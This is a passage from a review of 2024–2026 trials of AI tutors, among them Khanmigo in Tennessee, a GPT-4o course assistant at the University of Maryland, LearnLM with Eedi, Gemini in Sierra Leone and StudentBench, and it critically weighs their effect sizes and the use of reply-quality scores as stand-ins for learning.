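The other grades continued their usual remedial sessions. In these sessions, four schools used only practice programs, ten combined them with worksheets or small-group teaching, and four used no practice programs. The most common program was Waggle, which adapts to the student but has no conversational AI. Students in both groups attended 94% of their sessions, so time on Khan Academy replaced time on other remedial work, and the results already include any harm from that.

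### Gains in the first and second years

Over five terms, students in the Khanmigo grades finished each term an average of 1.3 national percentile ranks (0.04 SD) higher than comparison students with the same starting score. The p-value was 0.039 by the usual method and 0.051 by a method better suited to a trial with few clusters. The next table shows the effects over a whole school year, with approximate confidence intervals based on the standard errors.

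| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours on Khan Academy | 5.7 | 10.8 | n/a |
| Effect of being in a Khanmigo grade (SD) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Average share of terms that students spent in remediation | 84% | 61% | 72% |
| Implied effect on participants (SD) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

An effect of 0.06 SD is respectable for a program this size. It is twice Kraft's median for trials with more than 2,000 students, though the interval includes zero. The second year looks better than the first, as it did in the RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor, but the difference between the Tennessee years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). If it is real, the reason may be that practice nearly doubled, although Cognitive Tutor students used the software less in their better year.

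Students who were new to the program in the second year seemed to gain more (0.22 SD) than those who had also been in it the first year (0.09 SD). Oreopoulos and Low treat this result as exploratory because it comes from only 1,030 students who appeared in both years of the data. The returning students may have been harder to help, or they may have tired of the website.

MAP is a broad test, but it also determined what students practiced on Khan Academy, so some of the gain might reflect practice suited to that test. The researchers had registered Tennessee's annual state exam, TCAP, as a second main outcome. TCAP has no connection to Khan Academy's choice of exercises, so a gain there would be more convincing. The TCAP results for both years were still to come when the paper appeared in August 2026.

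### Why students who left remediation still counted

Students could leave the remedial sessions once their scores rose far enough. By the last term, 40% of the students in the analysis had left, but the researchers still counted them in their original groups.

Dropping the students who had finished remediation would have biased the comparison. If Khanmigo or the practice worked, it would push extra students over the threshold. The Khanmigo group would then lose the students who had been helped most, while the comparison group would lose only those who improved without the program. There are signs of this in the data. Among all the students, the Khanmigo group started each term 0.04 SD behind the comparison group, which could be chance. Among those still in remediation, the gap was 0.09 SD and statistically significant. Leaving out the students who had finished would have changed the effect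 per term only from 0.040 to 0.039 SD, but nobody could have known that in advance, so keeping them was still the right decision.

The cost of keeping them is that the intent-to-treat effect includes many students who were no longer getting the program. To estimate the effect on students who took part all year, the researchers divided by the share of terms that students spent in remediation. For the second year,

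effect on participants = 0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14 SD.

This assumes that students got no further benefit after leaving. If their earlier practice still helped them, some of the 0.084 came from them, and 0.14 is too high. The division also widens the confidence interval to between about zero and 0.28 SD, so the participant estimate is no stronger as evidence that the program works. The 0.08 is still the better figure for a district's planning, while the 0.14 is more relevant to a family whose child will be in the sessions all year.

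### Holt's 5 percent problem

The program did get students to practice. Students in the Khanmigo grades averaged 30 minutes a week on Khan Academy, while comparison students spent almost no time on it. The timetable allowed for more than two hours a week, but schools often canceled or shortened sessions for tests, assemblies and staff absences. Khan Academy recommends about 30 minutes a week, and few students elsewhere reach that.

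Makers of practice software often report gains for students who used a product as recommended. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) examines studies of this kind. *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math* (Horn, 2024) lists the gains in those studies: 0.26 SD for Khan Academy, 0.22 for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL. In each study, only about 5% of students had used the product as recommended (4.7% for Khan Academy). Holt compares this to a doctor who prescribes a drug to 100 patients and finds that 95 didn't take it as directed.

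If those 4.7% gained 0.26 SD and nobody else gained anything, the average gain would be 0.012 SD. The real average was presumably higher, since lighter users may have learned something too. But the 0.26 SD may be too high, because these students were not a random sample of their classes. The Tennessee results are a rough check, because struggling students there practiced for about the recommended time as a school requirement. Even the estimate for participants in the better year was only 0.14 SD, though many of the Tennessee comparison students were using rival software, so the comparison isn't exact.

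### What students sent to the tutor

Required sessions largely solved Holt's problem for practice, but students still used the tutor infrequently. Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo's message records to exercise records for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the typical (median) student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in just 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

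| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Anything unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Another demanded the answer, saying the problem was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again. The short answers are harder to interpret because Khanmigo mostly asks questions, and a cooperative student might reply with just a number. Still, students asked about the mathematics or explained a step in only about one message in seven.

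On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy changed the website so that the chat opened by itself shortly after the page loaded. The researchers detected no change in how often students sent messages, including after mistakes, or in how many they sent once they had started. This before-and-after comparison was not part of the randomized trial, but it suggests that having to click an icon had not kept students from asking for help.

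### Practice or conversation

Students in the Khanmigo grades got a new website, exercises matched to their level, a more uniform routine and an AI tutor at the same time, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. That would have required a third group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low still credit most of the gain to structured practice.

The researchers first compare the gain per hour with earlier evidence on Khan Academy. The second-year effect of 0.084 SD over 10.8 hours is about 0.008 SD per hour, and the estimate for both years together is 0.0072. Eames and colleagues (2026), including Oreopoulos, had studied Khan Academy without Khanmigo using the same MAP test. They estimated an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 in classrooms where students turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. At those rates, ten hours of practice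 without the AI tutor would raise scores by roughly 0.05 to 0.09 SD, a range that includes the Tennessee result.

The gain can be explained without the tutor, though the tutor may still have contributed to it. The 95% confidence interval for the Tennessee figure runs from about −0.001 to 0.015 SD per hour, so Khanmigo could have doubled the value of each hour without the comparison revealing it. Eames and colleagues' estimates also didn't come from a randomized trial. In Tennessee, an hour on Khan Academy replaced other mathematics practice, so its measured return may be lower than that of an extra hour.

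The researchers also compared students who had the program. Those who brought one more skill a week to proficiency scored 0.015 SD higher at the end of the term. Students who chatted more with Khanmigo also scored slightly higher, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of skills mastered. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because the adjustment would hide any benefit that came from Khanmigo helping students master more skills. Students may also chat more when they are struggling.

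The low use is a better reason to doubt that Khanmigo produced much of the gain. The median student didn't consult it in five out of six sessions in which they made a mistake, so the rare conversations would have had to be remarkably effective.

This uncertainty may not matter much to a district that already staffs remedial sessions. The program cost about $15 per student per year, so even a gain of 0.06 SD is good value. That price excludes the research team's support for the schools, and students in another district might practice less without it.

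### A tutor that starts the conversation

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more assertive tutor in the same district in March 2026. Nearly 7,000 students spent one class period on NUMI, a practice website the researchers built for the study. All students got videos, exercises and immediate marking. After a mistake, a randomly chosen half saw only a written solution. For the rest, an AI tutor automatically began to lead them through the solution, asking a short question at each step, though they could skip it.

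The website also required a randomly chosen half of the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The researchers expected this rule to make the tutor more useful, because a student who didn't understand a mistake would soon be stuck again. Students who had both the rule and the tutor averaged 2.3 of these walkthroughs in the period, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about the mathematics. The table compares them with students who had the rule but only written solutions.

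| | Written solutions | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Next attempt correct after a mistake | 31.7% | 40.2% |
| Further attempts needed to get one right | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Minutes until the next correct answer | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Test a week later, question like those in the first exercise | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| Test a week later, similar question on a topic not practiced | 33.9% | 34.1% |

The tutor clearly helped students recover from mistakes, though they took longer to do so. Part of the improvement came from a hint button that was also available on the next question, so some of the better answers were assisted. Even after a pessimistic adjustment for the hints, students with the tutor were 5.9 percentage points more likely to get the third question right after missing the second.

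The evidence that they learned more is weaker. The three-point lead a week later was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The researchers focus on this test question because almost everyone reached the first exercise, while the tutor slowed students down and left some with little or no time for the second. That reason is sensible, but the question also gave the most favorable result. When they used all four test questions to compare practiced with unpracticed topics, the tutor's extra benefit was 0.03 of a question, well within the margin of error. Among students without the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor did no better than those without it.

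Among students without AI, the rule raised the share who got three in a row in the first exercise from 30% to 58%, but it did not improve their test results. ASSISTments uses a similar streak, but at least in NUMI, the streak was a poor proxy for what students would remember a week later.

### Whether more use would mean more learning

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement is the main limit on AI tutoring in schools like these. Susanna Loeb of Stanford University takes a similar view of the wider research. She told LA School Report in September 2026 that researchers' "biggest finding is that the take-up is very low" (*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*).

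Low use limits what a tutor can achieve, but higher use may not bring large gains. Students gave NUMI's tutor much more attention than they gave Khanmigo, and it had at most a small effect on the later test, although the trial lasted only one class period. Oreopoulos and Low also cite an experiment by Robinson and colleagues (2026) on an AI reading platform in American elementary schools. Students used the platform for only minutes a week, even with time set aside for it. Encouragement from human tutors raised use but not achievement.

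Khan Academy has nevertheless redesigned Khanmigo to get more use. In April 2026 Khan said the tutor had been "a non-event" for many students, according to Miami Herald's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared it to someone sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help. Khan later explained in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that the tutor now prompts students to say how they reached an answer, though they can still decline. According to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*, Khanmigo also now receives information about which skills a student has mastered and can suggest reviewing earlier ones. This brings it closer to the older tutoring systems, which had a student model from the start.

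Khan rejects the idea that AI tutoring has failed. He writes that when students did engage with the first version, it probed their reasoning and "behaved like a human tutor". That may well be true, but it describes the tutor's replies, not what students learned from them. The redesigned version reached all of Khan Academy's partner districts in the summer of 2026, after the Tennessee trial had ended, so the trial can't show whether it works better.

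A new trial in Hamilton County should isolate the effect of an AI tutor. Liut and Oreopoulos (2026), in *NUMI*, registered a plan for about 1,800 students in 60 classrooms to use the NUMI website every week during 2026–27. A random half of each class will have the AI tutor in the first trimester, and the other half will have it in the second. Their preferred measure is a short test on material from two to four weeks earlier. They expect to detect effects as small as about 0.13 SD from the first trimester alone, or 0.09 to 0.10 SD from both. The whole Khanmigo program, including practice, had an effect of 0.08 SD in its better year. NUMI's narrower tests may show a larger gain, but the trial could miss the tutor's effect if it is only a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

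## A course tutor at the University of Maryland

In Tennessee, Khanmigo took over a fixed slot in the school day, but college students arrange most of their own studying. An assistant that answers questions at any hour might lead them to drop activities that would have taught them more. This would be an example of displacement, in which a new tool replaces other useful activity. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, reported signs of displacement in a randomized trial at the University of Maryland.

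The university had built a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant and tried it in a few dozen classes. Axel Persaud, who oversaw that pilot, said in the University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* that "the anecdotal reports have been pretty good". The provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a proper study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. She and Persaud are among the paper's authors, so any institutional bias would probably have favored the assistant.

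### The assistant and the lottery

The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model inside the university's online course platform. When a student asked a question, it searched materials the instructor had selected, such as slides and video transcripts, and based its answer on what it found. By default it answered directly. Instructors could switch it to a tutor mode that guided students toward the answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term. Most students therefore had something closer to the plain chat in the Turkish experiment than to its hint-giving tutor.

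The trial took place in fall 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in subjects from English to biology. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same course or similar ones, then randomly assigned instructors within each group. Half the instructors got the assistant, along with setup instructions, suggested talking points and a weekly email about how much their students were using it. Their students got links to a guide, and nobody had to use the assistant. The other instructors taught as usual.

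The effects below are differences between students whose instructors had the assistant and students whose instructors did not. The first column of results covers only sections of the same course, which make the closest comparison.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course (SD) | All courses (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 | −0.29 |
| Pages viewed on the course site | −0.37 | Similar |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 | Similar |
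| Recorded participation (quizzes, discussions, assignments) | −0.90 | Similar |

A fall of 0.37 SD would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Palmer's (2026) news report on the trial, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, described grades as "marginally reduced", which greatly understates a difference of this size. The estimate for all courses is less certain. Its p-value was below 0.10, and if it was also above 0.05, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 SD to about zero.

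Students with access also did no better on homework, and possibly worse. This is unusual, because chatbots in Turkey and Munich raised students' scores sharply while the students had access. The homework result suggests that the assistant did little of the Maryland students' assigned work, or that too few of them used it to affect the average.

### What the assistant might have displaced

In the National Bureau of Economic Research conference version of *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues accept that some of the drop in activity could be harmless. A student who asks the assistant when an essay is due doesn't need to open the course page. But the assistant can't take a quiz or join a class discussion for a student. If students skipped those activities because the assistant had already answered their questions, they lost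 practice, feedback and probably marks.

Students who used the assistant may also have talked to their instructors less. In sections that had it, they were more likely than non-users to report asking instructors fewer questions about the course content and sending them fewer messages. The university's call for volunteers, *AI Pilot Research Study*, had promised instructors fewer "repetitive questions during your office hours". A question that is repetitive for an instructor may still be useful to the student who asks it, since the conversation can reveal a misunderstanding.

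Students' requests to the assistant partly fit this account. *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* (L O L G O P, 2026) gives the full breakdown of 3,460 of them.

| What students asked for | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Information, explanations or solutions | 73.8% |
| Practice and test preparation | 11.3% |
| Help with course logistics | 7.6% |
| Other or unclear | 6.6% |
| Feedback on their own work | 0.7% |

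Only about 24 requests were for feedback on a student's own attempt, which is the main thing older tutoring systems provide. The largest category is harder to interpret because it combines requests for a solution with requests for an explanation. At Middlebury, students who used ChatGPT mainly for explanations did well on the later tests. Liu and colleagues rightly say that their categories don't directly show whether students were letting the tutor think for them.

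Few requests were about logistics, so questions about deadlines can't explain much of the fall in page views. The researchers concluded in the October paper that a tutor "may displace" existing learning activities, but wrote in the conference version that it "may reduce engagement" with them. The second wording is safer because the platform's records show less activity on the course site but don't show that the assistant replaced that activity.

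### A large loss from a tool that few students used

Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and neither version's abstract mentions this. Bartanen (2026) focuses on this low use in his critique, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* Bartanen, an education professor, praises the trial's ambition but argues that several of its main claims are unsupported or wrong. About 40% of the users had only one session. Most use came from one or two science and technology courses, mainly around exam dates, and most other courses had almost none. With so little use, he would have expected no measurable effect, and he writes that the large negative effects "lack face validity".

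A calculation supports him. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, dividing the overall effect by the share who used it gives the average effect per user, as in the Tennessee trial. For grades, this is −0.37 / 0.15, or about −2.5 SD. That harm would be larger than the benefit Bloom reported from tutoring, even though many users opened the assistant only once. For participation, the effect would be −6 SD. Students can't complete fewer than zero activities, so a fall that large would be possible only if average participation were at least six standard deviations above zero. Uptake may have been somewhat higher in the sections of the same course, but it would have to be several times higher to make these figures believable.

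The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it, so most of the difference can't have come from students' own use. This rules out the simplest version of displacement, in which a student asks the assistant instead of doing the coursework. The survey answers do little to explain the difference, because they compare the few students who used the assistant with their classmates, and those students chose to use it.

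The assistant could still have affected students who didn't use it. Instructors assigned the assistant might have taught differently, for example by setting fewer online discussions or answering fewer questions. Its presence might also have made AI seem more acceptable in the course, leading students to use ChatGPT, which the university's records would not capture. Liu and colleagues say readers must consider the wider AI environment when interpreting the results, and students in both groups had other AI tools available. But a weekly email and some links seem unlikely to have changed behavior so much in courses where hardly anyone opened the assistant.

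### Thirty instructors

The other explanation is that the instructors who got the assistant happened to differ from those who did not. Matching sections of the same course removes differences between courses but not between teachers. Instructors qualified only if they taught one section of a course whose other sections had different instructors. In the Oklahoma trial of Cognitive Tutor, by contrast, every teacher taught both with and without the software. At Maryland, if an instructor with the assistant graded more strictly than one without it, the assistant would appear to have harmed students even if it had not.

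Random assignment balances such differences on average, but each group had only 15 instructors, and fewer in the analysis limited to sections of the same course. If differences between instructors accounted for a fifth of the variation in grades, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.16 SD in about a third of trials this size. A gap of 0.37 SD would be much rarer, so chance may not explain all of it, but it could easily have made a small effect look large.

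Recorded participation depends even more on the instructor, who decides how many quizzes and discussions to put online. If one instructor sets ten online quizzes and another sets three, their students will differ greatly in recorded participation, and probably in page views and active days, even if they are equally diligent. These three measures show effects in the same direction, but they come from the same few instructors and shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

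Grades may also have been biased, because the instructors who set them knew whether their section had the assistant, and an instructor who suspected students of relying on AI might have marked more strictly. Federal reviewers disregarded course grades in the Oklahoma trial for a similar reason. Grades may also include credit for participation, so a student who skips a quiz could lose marks without learning less. A fall in grades matters to students in itself, but it is weaker evidence about learning than a fall in scores on a common test that students take without assistance and outsiders mark.

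The number of instructors who took part is also somewhat uncertain. *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (Clark, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from the project team, describes a study with more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. The paper reports 30 instructors and 2,379 students. The abstract may include people who signed up but never entered the trial. But if instructors left after the lottery, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

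These problems affect one result less. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for other students. Both groups had the same instructors, so a strict grader who lowered everyone's marks equally could not have produced that gap. But the researchers found little other evidence that the effects differed between groups, and a gap in one of several comparisons could be due to chance.

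When recruiting instructors, the researchers planned to track students' longer-term performance and whether they stayed in their majors. If students from the sections with the assistant also did worse in their next course, under instructors who knew nothing about the trial, the case that they had really learned less would be much stronger.

### Other course assistants

Other university experiments give little reason to expect a loss as large as Maryland's. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* tested a similar assistant, also linked to course materials, in an introductory marketing course. It found no significant difference in performance, and students who used it more did no better or worse.

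In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) directly tested whether an AI tutor displaces reading. They gave 334 university students a textbook passage to study for an exam, with a reward for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD and did not reduce reading effort. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. This is good evidence that an AI tutor need not displace reading, but students in an experiment with one text and a reward have less reason to skip the reading than students in a semester-long course.

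In large undergraduate courses, Meyer, Page and Mata tested a chatbot that messaged students instead of waiting for questions. It raised students' final grades and increased their use of academic support such as tutoring. The Maryland assistant did nothing unless a student opened it. Khanmigo worked in much the same way in Tennessee, where most students rarely asked for help.

Rice told Palmer that the Maryland study had produced no "clear findings". The university has put off wider use of the assistant and now tells instructors to use it as a supplement to coursework and office hours. This advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test it.

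### Goblins in Arizona

The lead researcher, Jing Liu, also studied an AI tutor that schools used very differently. That paper is *Teacher-Mediated Multimodal Platform and Math Achievement*, by Anika Alam, Nicolas Dominguez-Mel and Liu, according to Stanford SCALE's list of education research, *Middle School (6-8)*. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that Liu wanted the two October 2026 papers to appear together to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad.

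The second study followed 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, a suburban district near Phoenix, during 2025–26. Their teachers could assign math problems on a website called Goblins. Its AI tutor gave step-by-step help through text, speech or a shared whiteboard, and could appear as a talking cartoon of the student's own teacher. The district encouraged teachers to use it with struggling students, but some teachers assigned it to whole classes and others ignored it.

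Students who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on the MAP mathematics test than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. Half the students solved that many problems, which is impressive for practice software. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, the amount makers of such software more often recommend.

Students were not assigned to Goblins at random, and those who did more problems may simply have been more motivated. The size of the gain is another reason for caution. The company estimates that two problems take about five minutes, so 50 would take about two hours. A gain of 0.11 SD in two hours would be roughly six times the best hourly rate that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy. Many students in the group did more than the minimum, but even eight hours of practice would imply a higher rate than Khan Academy's.

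Goblins advertises a gain of about 0.24 SD from two problems a week and attributes it to the same study. That is more than twice the figure that Barshay and Stanford SCALE give, and the company doesn't explain the difference on its page.

The two studies answer different questions, so they contradict each other less than Barshay's title suggests. The Maryland trial estimated the effect on everyone whose instructor was offered an assistant, including the 85% who never opened it. The Arizona study compared students who practiced regularly with those who did not, a method that tends to favor the software. Both results would be unsurprising even if the two tools had the same small effect on their users.

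The way teachers used the tools could still matter. In Arizona, the problems on Goblins were the assigned work, so students who used the tutor were also doing what the teacher had set. At Maryland, the assistant was an optional addition to the coursework, so students could more easily use it as a substitute for doing the work themselves. Accelerate, which commissioned the Arizona study, hopes to fund a randomized trial of Goblins, which could show how much of the 0.11 SD comes from the software.

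## Whether good replies predict learning

The Maryland trial took a semester and still left its main result in doubt. A developer who has to choose between two versions of a tutor this week will score their replies instead of running a trial. The score is a surrogate measure of learning, as cholesterol can be a surrogate for heart attacks in a drug trial. A surrogate is useful only if it leads to the same choice as the slower measurement would.

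### What a surrogate has to do

A reply score must meet two conditions to replace a direct measure of learning. First, it must predict learning, so that students who get higher-scoring replies learn more. Second, the tutor must affect learning only through what the score measures, so that if two tutors' replies score the same, their students should learn the same amount.

The second condition is much harder to meet, as an invented example shows. Suppose that students' learning depends on the replies they get and on how much they practice:

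gain in test score = 1 × rating of the replies + 2 × problems the student solves alone.

Tutor A writes thorough explanations, which students read instead of practicing. Tutor B writes plainer replies and sends students back to the exercises.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of replies (out of 10) | 8 | 6 |
| Problems the average student solves alone | 2 | 5 |
| Average gain in test score | 8 + 4 = 12 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

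For either tutor, students who do the same amount of practice gain one more point when their replies rate one point higher. A researcher who studied only tutor A's students would conclude that ratings predict learning, and would expect them to gain two points more than tutor B's students. Tutor B's students actually gain four points more, because they practice more and the rating doesn't measure practice. The researcher would have to measure ratings and learning for several different tutors to find the mistake, since adding more of tutor A's students wouldn't reveal it.

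*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes a similar point about AI benchmarks in general. It treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a school exam, and argues that drawing a conclusion from a score requires explicit assumptions that link the score to the conclusion.

### Which links researchers have checked

Few studies of language-model tutors collect the data needed to test these conditions. Adak and colleagues audited 88 studies and sorted them by the strongest claim about learners that each could support.

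| Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality of single replies or components | 12 |
| Teaching quality | 49 |
| Students' later behavior or success on a task | 17 |
| Learning in real people | 9 |
| Delayed retention, or transfer to new material | 1 |

Studies with evidence on teaching quality or something stronger outnumber those that measured learning by more than seven to one.

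Researchers have done more to check whether the scores agree with expert opinion. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), undergraduates and doctoral students with experience of tutoring mathematics rated replies that a language model had also rated. The rank correlation for overall quality was 0.71, where 1 would mean that the tutors and the model put the replies in the same order. A model can therefore approximate an experienced tutor's judgment fairly well, but this doesn't show that the tutor's judgment predicts what students learn.

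*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* comes closer to testing that. It classified 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university course by how directly they helped, then looked at the students' results on three later exams. Knowing how direct the help was added little to predictions based on students' earlier achievement and how they had talked to the chatbot. However, over 95% of the replies either explained something or solved the problem outright. With so little variation, even an important difference between kinds of help would have been hard to detect.

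### A supervised tutor in British schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, describes the most careful trial to report both the quality of the tutor's replies and students' later success. LearnLM was a version of Gemini trained for teaching, and Eedi is a mathematics website that many British schools use. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools.

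Eedi teaches in short units of multiple-choice questions. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, they received help and then tried it again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a prewritten hint about their mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor. They then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it. The screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

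The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes drafts with edits of only one or two characters, usually to an emoji. A later check found five factual errors and nothing harmful. These are excellent results by the usual standards of reply quality.

| Share of students who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
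|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best evidence about learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. Human tutoring beat written hints by 26 percentage points on the second attempt but by less than 5 on the next unit. Success straight after help is therefore a poor proxy even for success one unit later. A tutor can easily lead a student to the right answer on the current question, especially when the student has already ruled out one of only four options.

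Google and Eedi describe LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next unit as a "clear advantage". Under their statistical model, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying between −1.4 and 12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and the probability that supervised LearnLM was better is 93.6%. That is encouraging, but the advantage isn't clear, because the interval includes zero. The true difference could also be larger than measured, because some tutors said they had learned new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts, which they may have used in their own chats.

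### What supervision leaves untested

The trial tested LearnLM working with a qualified teacher, so it doesn't show how well LearnLM would do alone. Teachers approved 74.4% of its drafts without edits, but one badly judged message might lose a student's attention. If each draft had the same independent chance of approval, only about 5% of ten-message conversations would need no edits (0.744 to the tenth power).

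About 44% of the edits adjusted the pace of the conversation, usually because LearnLM kept producing guiding questions after the student had run out of patience. One tutor described students who had found the answer and wanted to move on while LearnLM's drafts suggested they "dig a little deeper". Another 20% or so of the edits changed the tone. Many scoring schemes reward guiding questions, so they might well rate LearnLM's draft above the version an experienced teacher chose to send.

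A tutor's approval of a message is also a way of scoring the reply, and it may be a generous one. 82% of the tutors chose the ability to support several students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature, and a tutor with several chats open may approve a message that is only good enough. Testing the model alone would require a third kind of chat, with no supervisor, which Google and Eedi ruled out to protect the students.

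### Gemini in Sierra Leone

The LearnLM team's next trial removed the supervisor from the chat but gave the classroom teacher a large role. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which the team wrote with the organization Fab AI, describes the Sierra Leone experiment in which pairs of students used Gemini in half their mathematics lessons. The researchers randomly assigned 48 classrooms within 12 schools. They registered their plan on September 18, 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025), and lessons began on October 6.

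The gain of 0.26 SD has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.03 to 0.49, because the trial had only 48 classrooms. The measurement was otherwise strong. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the test and scored it without knowing which students had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered material taught during the trial, and half covered broader mathematics, including work from earlier grades. Stronger students gained more, though the researchers say they had hoped weaker students would.

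The replies also scored well. The researchers used a smaller Gemini model to classify 113,344 messages. The model classified 76.4% of the tutor's messages as asking a question that guided the student, and 2.1% as giving a direct solution. The trial produced evidence of both good replies and learning, but the researchers couldn't match conversations to individual test results because students shared tablets and changed devices between lessons. So nobody knows whether the pairs who got more guiding questions learned more. The team plans to link tutoring behavior to learning in later trials.

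Google also updated the app during the trial, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. The researchers accepted this because an ordinary school would also experience such updates. The measured gain therefore can't be attributed to either model alone, unlike a benchmark score, which comes from testing one exact version.

Google says in its marketing that students who used the tutor for at least 12 hours gained enough to move from the 50th to the 64th percentile. The intent-to-treat effect of 0.26 SD corresponds to the 60th. The larger number comes from an estimate of 0.38 SD for reaching 12 hours, which is close to 0.26 divided by the 69% of students who did so. Dividing this way assumes that everyone else in the Gemini classes gained nothing. The trial's estimate of 0.016 SD per hour would give only 0.19 SD for 12 hours.

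### StudentBench

In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared many models with one another and with human tutors in a much larger experiment. It recruited 2,383 adults, most aged 18 to 24, and paid each $50 per session. Participants took a 27-question test modeled on the quantitative or verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. They reviewed their mistakes for about five minutes, spent an hour with a tutor or with unrelated videos, then took a second test with new questions.

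The researchers randomly assigned each session to a language model, a human tutor or the videos. Each section had 13 AI tutors, which taught by text chat with brief instructions and set their own practice problems. The human tutors taught by video call. They had written GRE questions professionally or had tutored for the exam for at least five years.

Participants who watched the videos improved by 7.8 percentage points, perhaps because they had reviewed their mistakes and become used to the format. AI tutoring added 6.2 points to that, and human tutoring added 7.0. The 6.2 points amount to two questions at most, or about 0.3 SD of the scores on the first test. That is a reasonable gain for an hour's work, though the second test followed immediately and covered the same concepts.

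Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI tutoring is equivalent to expert human tutoring. Failing to find a difference isn't enough to support this, because a small study can miss a large difference. They therefore set a margin of 0.25 SD of the gains, or 4.1 percentage points, and tested whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within it. AI tutors trailed by 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 1.0, which is within the margin.

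The margin was generous, because human tutoring added only 7.0 points and an AI tutor could have lost more than half of that benefit and still counted as equivalent. The actual result was better, since the interval rules out a loss of more than about a third. But equivalence held only for the combined scores and the quantitative section. In the verbal section, AI tutors trailed by 2.2 points and failed the equivalence test.

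The human side of the comparison was also small, with 140 sessions and nine tutors per section. Many of those sessions shared a tutor or a student, so they provide much less information than 140 independent sessions would. The combined result held when the researchers left out students who had taken both sections, and when they left out each tutor in turn. A simpler check that did not adjust for starting scores did not establish equivalence in either section.

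### The cost gap and the speed of replies

The cheapest AI tutor, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, cost about 7 cents per session and passed a separate equivalence test against human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues price human tutoring at $75 an hour and divide each cost by the total gain. Each percentage point of gain costs about half a cent with Gemma and $4.81 with a human tutor, 918 times as much.

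That comparison uses the cost of running a model and the market price of a human tutor, and leaves out the cost of building the website and supporting its users. It also counts the 7.8 points that people gained without a tutor as part of each tutor's effect. Subtracting those points still leaves a ratio of more than 800. Even with a large allowance for the website, the AI tutor would be far cheaper.

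The researchers also looked for features of a session that went with larger gains. In the quantitative section, they found a chain of associations:

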